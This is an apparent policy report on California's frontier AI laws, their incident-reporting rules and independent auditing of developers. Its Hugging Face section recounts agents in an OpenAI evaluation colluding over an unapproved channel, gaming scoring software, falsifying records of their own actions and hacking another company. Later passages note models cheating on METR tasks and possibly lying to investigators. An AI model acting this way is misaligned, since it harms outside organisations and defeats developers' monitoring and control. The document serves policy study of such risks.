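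Two public disputes, both involving OpenAI, have tested whether companies follow their own documents. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that the company had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

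That defense may be right, but it also shows that the law lets a company write a commitment loosely and then interpret it in its own favor. A court could reject a strained reading only after the attorney general had brought a case.

The Midas Project complained again in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but the group said it had not published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI carried out such assessments under its framework, SB 53 required it to publish summaries when it released the models.

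Legislators don't know how well the other companies are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Cal OES has released little information to the public, and the law hasn't yet required it to release more. Its first annual report on incidents and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are both due from 1 January 2027, and both must use anonymous, combined figures. Because there are so few large frontier developers, even a brief description of an incident might identify the company involved, which gives officials a reason to keep the reports vague.

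### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The law's most serious test came in its seventh month. In early July, OpenAI ran an experiment to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep each one isolated. To measure their ability accurately, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

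The best public account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and began to look for ways to cheat. Over several days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work. On 11 July they started to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 took part.

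OpenAI first reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Some had also practiced falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the following days. Cal OES did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

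He was clearly right about three of the four categories. No tampering with or theft of OpenAI's weights had hurt anyone. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but this injured nobody. The attack was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but no public information suggests that it caused damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The deception category is much closer. It has three parts, and each is open to argument.

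The agents had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They falsified records and used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI could answer that their target was scoring software rather than its oversight of them. But OpenAI's staff would also read the falsified records to find out what had happened.

The behavior also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. In the statute, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed the experiment to test whether a model could exploit a software flaw, not whether it would falsify its own records, so the exemption probably does not apply. KQED's article reads the exemption more broadly and treats the whole experiment as exempt because it was a safety evaluation.

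Last, the deception had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's best defense is that the agents were trying to pass a test, which is far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of agents had cooperated for days to attack another company without any human noticing in time, and the same conduct against a hospital network or a power company could kill people.

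A court could reasonably decide this either way. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, so Cal OES's view is not final. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November.

### Whether the deadlines would have helped

Even a clear duty to report would not have sped up disclosure much in July. If OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, for instance, its report would have been due by 4 August, and the company had already made the news public by then. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because the attack posed no imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

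OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If the law had covered such precursors and OpenAI had noticed one on, say, 20 May, Cal OES would have had a report by 4 June, more than a month before the attack. The agency might not have done anything useful with the report, but it would have had a reason to call the company.

SB 53 also doesn't define what it means to "discover" an incident. A company might notice strange network traffic one week, link it to a model the next, and decide a month later that the event met the legal definition. The 15-day reporting period could start at any of these points. A company that wants more time to report therefore has a reason to investigate slowly.

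Without a report to the state, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to share. METR received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and praised the company's openness. But OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of the company's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and response. OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information. METR acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A state investigator with legal powers would not depend on such invitations.

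### The case for a wider definition

The legislature knew the definition was narrow when it passed SB 53. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that none of the companies' models had reached the reporting thresholds at that time. The politics changed over the summer, after Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems and Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require reports of any of these incidents.

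Governor Newsom's September order asked officials to consider a wider definition. As reasons, he cited agents that had worked together to defeat security measures and hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and people who had apparently tried to use AI to create biological weapons.

By then OpenAI wanted a stronger law, although it had opposed SB 53 before it passed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A large company can support new duties partly because they may burden its smaller competitors more. That concern is weaker here because a wider duty to report would apply first to companies whose agents break into systems.

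A Cal OES spokesperson defended the existing reporting threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is fair because AI agents often take small unauthorized actions, such as reading a file outside their assigned folder. If each one required a report, the agency would receive thousands of trivial filings and might miss a serious one.

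SB 1047 would instead have required a report within 72 hours of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. The bill's wording suggests he is probably right, though OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack increased the risk.

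A simpler rule would avoid that dispute. The state could require a report whenever a model gains access to another organization's computers without permission or defeats the controls meant to contain it, regardless of the damage and even during a test. Engineers can usually establish those facts within days, whereas it is harder for them to agree on whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots have been able since 1976 to report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs, so that investigators can learn from them.

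Even a wider definition would leave companies with an incentive not to look for incidents. The duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents closely will report more than one that does not. To get accurate figures, a legislature would also have to require monitoring.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the law most similar to SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation, including for repeat violations. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

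New York's faster deadline would probably not have brought the July attack to the state's attention, because the developer probably would not have had to report it. The state's legislature originally passed a definition of a reportable incident much like the one in SB 1047, which covered a model's unrequested behavior if it gave evidence of greater risk. Amendments in March 2026 replaced much of the law's text with wording modeled on California's.

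Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that combined published safety plans with annual outside audits. The law that New York enacted, like California's, does not require these audits.

Illinois acted last, in mid-2026, with SB 315. According to KPMG (2026), it is based on the New York and California laws, keeps their core duties to publish safety protocols and risk assessments and to report critical safety incidents, and adds further requirements. KPMG thinks the three laws could together become a national standard in practice. CSIS also sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that take the same approach.

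This convergence mostly helps developers. They can write one framework and adapt it for each state, and a team that can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can also meet California's 15-day one. But states may copy one another's mistakes. Developers will also face different rules again if California widens its definition of an incident in 2027, at least until the other states do the same.

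### Does disclosure make anyone safer?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start. AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and a disclosure law holds developers to their own safety commitments without writing any particular method into statute. Oldham's ballot initiative, which listed tests that leading models had already mastered, shows how detailed rules can go out of date. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an outdated test at any time, as long as it publishes and explains any material change to its framework.

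Requiring disclosure can also protect a careful company from a careless rival. Before the law, a developer that published its safety plan exposed itself to criticism that a competitor could avoid by publishing nothing. The law now requires both to publish. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation preferred this approach to SB 1047, which it called heavy-handed, but warned that the law's value depends on how the state carries it out and that the quarterly summaries could become a formality.

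Supporters of stricter rules mainly object that companies set their own standards. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that the legislature had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied.

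The law may even reward companies for making vague promises. One company might promise to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a test of weapons knowledge, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If each then releases a model that scores 65%, only the first company has broken the law.

SB 53 also allows a company to abandon a promise or lower its standards, provided it publishes the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute found in its summer index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development as their models approached certain dangers, according to KQED. Disclosure let outsiders see these changes but did not prevent them.

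Opponents of state regulation draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the California and New York frontier laws as among the misguided mandates spreading from state to state. Opponents argue that if documents don't prevent accidents, they only take up the time of people who could be working on safety, and that every additional state multiplies the work. The July attack supports part of this argument, since it happened after SB 53 had been in force for six months.

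The claim about burden is weaker, because large developers had already written most of these documents and a smaller developer's transparency report consists of facts it would put on a product page. The doubt about benefits is harder to answer, since nobody has shown that SB 53 prevented an incident in its first 11 months. But the law has given outsiders specific promises to compare with a company's conduct. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring its safeguards only because OpenAI had published them. However, the group had only public documents to work from and could not check inside the company to see which side was right.

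## Having independent organizations check safety claims

Unlike the Midas Project, an independent verifier can look inside a company if the company or the law allows it. Newsom's experts recommended such checks because developers may withhold bad news, which is also why investors want audited accounts. A state could send its own inspectors, but engineers who can test a frontier model earn far more at AI companies than at a state agency.

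One danger of outside checks is that a superficial one may lead legislators, customers and juries to trust a company more than they would have with no check.

### Choices in designing the system

Lawmakers have to decide who picks the verifier, who pays it, what it may see, who reads its findings, and whether a developer may decline. The table compares METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack with the laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026.

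| | METR's investigation of OpenAI | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the verifier** | OpenAI | The developer | The developer |
| **Who pays** | METR's donors, with free computing from OpenAI | The developer | The developer, if it hires one |
| **Access** | What OpenAI agreed to show | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | What the developer agrees to show |
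| **Who reads the findings** | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | State officials; the public gets a summary | No rule |
| **Can the developer decline?** | Yes | No, large developers need an audit every year | Yes |

A developer that picks its own verifier can find one that understands its systems, but it can also look for a lenient one. If the state assigns the verifier, the developer can't choose a lenient one, but it has to open its servers to people it may not trust. Wider access helps verifiers find more problems but also creates more ways for trade secrets or a model's weights to leak.

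Publishing an audit involves a similar trade-off, because the details that let other researchers check it may also help a rival or an attacker. Illinois lets its attorney general and emergency management agency read the full audit while the public sees a summary, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law and disclose its own conflicts of interest.

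A voluntary system lets a new profession gain experience before the law depends on it. But careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, and the state has more reason to worry about the others.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 draws on a theory called regulatory markets, which is most closely associated with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The system would work in four steps:

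1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government tracks how each regulator's clients perform and withdraws the license of any regulator that fails.

Private regulators could pay engineers market salaries and change a test in weeks, while a California agency might need a year of rulemaking. Competition should also reward whoever finds a cheaper or more accurate test.

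Verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. There are few large frontier developers, so each verifier would depend heavily on each client. For example, a verifier with four clients who pay it equally would lose a quarter of its income if it failed one and that client left.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government regulates the verifiers. A verifier that loses its license loses all four clients. But it can still expect to make more money by being lenient whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in four. The theory therefore works only if the government checks the verifiers' work often and well.

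Judging whether a verifier is rigorous is harder for catastrophic risk than for most hazards, because disasters are rare and a lenient verifier could have a spotless record for years. The state would have to repeat a sample of the tests itself or track near misses, but SB 53 requires developers to report very few near misses.

### Evidence from other audits

Financial auditing has the longest record. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both firms had collapsed by the end of 2002. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work.

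Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The figures don't prove that auditors were lenient because clients paid them, since an auditor can also be rushed or careless. They do suggest that auditors need inspectors, even in a profession that has had standards for a century.

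*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the conflict of interest more directly, in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

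The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also far easier to measure than the chance that a model will evade its developer. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings when the company they audit picks and pays them, and that a state can largely fix this.

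### How SB 813 changed

The original 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have rewarded developers for being certified by private bodies designated by the attorney general. If somebody sued a certified developer over harm from its AI, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This "rebuttable presumption" was a form of safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated condition.

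The best argument for the presumption was that developers would volunteer for checks the state had no power to impose, because certification would be worth money to them. The objection was that a private body whose customers were developers would in effect be selling them protection from lawsuits. If it mistakenly certified a dangerous product, the people the product hurt would bear much of the loss. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

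McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, adding a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. By the summer, the bill no longer included the presumption. The seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum set for complying with state law and an advanced set for companies that wanted to show they did more.

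The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. According to the Assembly committee, it also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would go through the state's ordinary rulemaking process. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, thought a standing body was the bill's main strength because it could update standards that would become outdated if written into statute.

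In August the legislature removed the commission and gave GovOps a smaller role. The compromise won broad support, and the Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, with no senator voting against it. But the compromise also removed developers' main reason to take part.

### What SB 813 requires

The statute that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, mostly gives instructions to GovOps. It has until 1 January 2028 to finish them, though Newsom's September order moved the posting of the application rules and criteria up to May 2027. GovOps must:

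- decide what an applicant has to submit, including its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use;
- publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs);
- write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity;
- convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

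To qualify, an organization will have to show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods. GovOps must also consider whether it has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO should also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company.

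These rules prohibit a developer from paying an IVO only if its report is favorable. The subtler problem from Gujarat remains, because a developer can still choose its verifier, pay it, and hire a different one the next year. The statute does not cap the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client, or stop an IVO's staff from taking a job with a developer they have just assessed. GovOps could address both gaps in its criteria.

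Each IVO must send GovOps and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance. It does not have to report what it found about any model.

The law requires even less of developers. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it builds, sells or uses AI in California. If a developer does hire one, the law doesn't entitle the IVO to see anything in particular. A company isn't liable merely because it fails to meet a standard, and designating an IVO doesn't mean the state endorses any model. GovOps has a deadline for deciding how it will designate IVOs, but not for designating the first one.

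A small part of the safe harbor remains. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can present a favorable audit to the jury, but the injured person can also use an audit to show that the developer ignored warnings. This gives careful developers some reason to commission audits, though a company that expects bad findings may prefer not to have a written record of them.

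### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors. GovOps must set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors on the registry may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

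A firm that checks whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework would therefore have to register. A research group that only measures how well a model can hack probably would not, because it isn't checking compliance with any law. Registration allows a firm to practice, but designation as an IVO is harder to get because GovOps has to find that the organization has expertise in assessing risk.

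The registry responds to a complaint from industry. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct, and called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee listed six earlier California efforts to require independent AI audits, including one in a draft of SB 53, none of which had become law by July 2026. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who could perform them.

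Legislators won't require audits until there are auditors, and few people train as auditors without customers. The two laws may break this stalemate, but timing could still be a problem. AB 1, the December bill, would make verification mandatory, and if the mandate began in 2028, developers would need auditors a year before the registry's statutory deadline.

The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both bills because California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing GovOps to align with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits companies have already done for similar laws. OpenAI supported both bills.

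Connecticut and Virginia have also passed verification laws. Connecticut's SB 5 uses a pilot program. This is easier to abandon than California's permanent system if it works badly, but it gives auditors less reason to invest in staff. TechNet, an association that opposed SB 813, cited Connecticut's program and a proposal in Ohio as evidence that developers might face incompatible ideas of good practice. California will probably learn more from Illinois's annual audits, because every large developer has to undergo them.

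### What verification costs

METR's investigation of OpenAI is the best available guide to the cost of an independent check. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. The work took six days instead of the planned two, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages.

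The sum is small for a developer but large for a nonprofit. Four such investigations a year would cost $1.6 million in computing, about 0.3% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Covering five developers would cost $8 million a year, excluding salaries. A state could easily raise that with a fee on large developers, so the expense is a weak argument against verification. The harder problem is that without such a fund, a verifier has to accept help from the company it is judging.

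The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the records, but a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them about what it read. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the reading. A verifier could reduce the risk by having a rival company's model repeat part of the analysis, but the first developer would then have to let a competitor's product process its confidential records.

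An IVO may not be able to work this way under SB 813. Free credits are not payment at a market rate, and a verifier that can't finish its work without the developer's model arguably has the operational dependence that the statute warns against. GovOps will have to decide whether to allow the credits. If it forbids them without providing other funding, it may disqualify the most experienced evaluators.

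### Who is available, and on what terms

METR lists about 25 technical staff. It is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from those companies. Few organizations can do similar work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and announces that Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

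The terms of these arrangements vary even within one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed one of Anthropic's safety documents using that document alone. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, relied on much deeper access. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

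That is a legitimate reason, and Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the redactions mattered. But readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A state could do better by letting an official read the full version in confidence, as Illinois does.

OpenAI's terms were similar in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

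Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the problem goes beyond contracts. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's frank reports on OpenAI suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, and only a statute can fix that problem. Anthropic has called for mandatory independent evaluation and proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

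Even a well-funded verifier with full access would have trouble deciding what to measure. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number reliable.

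In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right goal yet. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are too friendly to the companies. SB 813's annual reports would describe an IVO's methods, but those scientists would also need its findings, which SB 813 lets it keep private, to judge whether it had applied the methods honestly.

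## Setting safety standards, shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI

If a verifier designated under SB 813 finds that a model is dangerous, it can warn the developer, but the developer doesn't have to change anything. A state that wants more control can set safety standards, give itself the power to order a shutdown, or limit how much companies use AI to do the research that produces the next model. The legislature first tried to constrain developers directly in 2024 with SB 1047. The bills introduced in December 2026 go considerably further.

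### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and tampering, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's planned tests and safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

A "full shutdown" meant ceasing to train the model and to run any copy or modified version under the developer's control, but it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed their own way to cut off a customer with enough computing power to train a covered model.

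Before releasing the model or using it internally, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

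Courts judge ordinary negligence cases by a standard of reasonable care. In a well-known version by Judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a $2 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be careless. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet measure a one-point change in the chance of such a disaster.

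Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have advised the Government Operations Agency and approved the agency's regulations, including any change to the definition of a covered model.

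### The case for and against the bill

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and called it a bare minimum. Supporters' best argument was that the bill mostly made existing promises enforceable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had pledged to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Supporters also argued that lawsuits after a disaster would come too late, because no company could compensate the families of thousands of people killed. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded after the August 2024 amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

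OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle such risks. Others argued that the state should regulate harmful uses, because a general-purpose model is like an electric motor, which can be used in a blender or a bomb. Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group, warned that the bill would harm open-weight development and university research.

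The strongest objection concerned open-weight models. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause critical harm, unless whoever modified it had spent more than $10 million doing so. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for far less than that, so a developer could have confidently published its weights only if the model lacked the dangerous ability to begin with. Supporters thought this was the right result because nobody can recall published weights. Opponents thought it would end the open release of the best models, on which start-ups and universities depend. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether the benefits of a very capable open-weight model are worth the danger.

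### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom accepted much of the bill's premise. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he objected to the bill's method.

Newsom thought the bill selected models by size and cost rather than risk. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". Developers have since made small models surprisingly capable through distillation and longer reasoning, which partly supports his view. But the agents that escaped their tests in 2026 came from leading developers, and a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill.

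He also objected that the bill ignored where a company deployed a model, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. That criticism looks weaker now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and a law limited to high-risk deployments would not have covered them. It still holds for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend on how people use a model.

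Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI systems were developing. That was a reasonable demand in 2024, because the evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratory demonstrations and theory. The incidents of 2026 have made that demand a much weaker reason to wait, although they don't show that SB 1047's remedies would have worked.

Governor Newsom called for a framework that could adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 was more adaptable than he implied, because it required an agency to update the thresholds. SB 53 leaves those updates to the legislature.

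CalMatters reported that the veto rested largely on the claim that the bill would curtail innovation. Nobody can test that claim, because the bill never took effect. The industry's growth under SB 53 is weak evidence for or against it, because SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements.

Finally, Newsom pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Of his reasons, this one has held up least well, because Congress passed no general AI statute in the next two years, and by November 2026 Newsom himself was citing federal inaction as a reason for California to go further. Federal lawmakers have meanwhile begun to consider one of the bill's main ideas. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to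 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

SB 1047 might not have prevented the July attack. Its duty to assess a model before use did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The bill would have required the company to have a shutdown capability, but the company could not have used it against activity it hadn't noticed. The bill's annual audits might have exposed the weak monitoring beforehand if the auditor had examined how the company isolated its tests.

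### The November 2026 report

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) had introduced the report's four outside advisers in September:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first chief digital officer
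- Gillian Hadfield, the Johns Hopkins professor whose theory of regulatory markets influenced SB 813
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute

Their final advice went beyond the four questions in N-9-26. In the summary by the Governor of California, the recommendations are:

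- The state, instead of each company, should set baseline safety standards.
- Independent organizations should test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report a wider range of incidents.
- Companies should develop containment plans for shutting down their models, and someone independent should verify them. In an emergency, the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown.
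- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and companies should disclose how far they have automated their own research.

Under SB 53, a company that promises little has little to comply with. State standards would fix this weakness. The state could require a particular safeguard, such as cutting test agents off from the internet. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule may become outdated. The state could instead set a required result, such as a maximum score on a test of weapons knowledge, and let developers choose how to achieve it. This kind of rule lasts longer but depends on a good test, and developers may train models to do badly on that test. Finally, the state could prescribe a process, such as requiring companies to finish certain evaluations before using a new model internally. A process rule is probably the safest place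 to start, because the state can write one before scientists agree on how to measure danger.

The proposal's breadth is harder to defend. The governor's office wrote that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. Taken literally, that would include a five-person start-up with a harmless image generator.

### How people reacted

Governor-elect Becerra said the panel had given him a starting point and that companies must earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises", Newsroom America reported. He did not endorse a particular shutdown power or cap. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report and described it as including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's summary refers instead to a power to cap it, which, unlike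 a ban, would have no effect unless an official used it.

The largest companies have supported regulation in general terms without committing to California's version. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favored government action to help pace AI development but put off concrete proposals on pacing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In its summary, Microsoft asked only for an "evidence-based conversation" about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was firmer, writing in a post quoted by Newsweek that governments will need to define a safe frontier for AI development in law in 2027.

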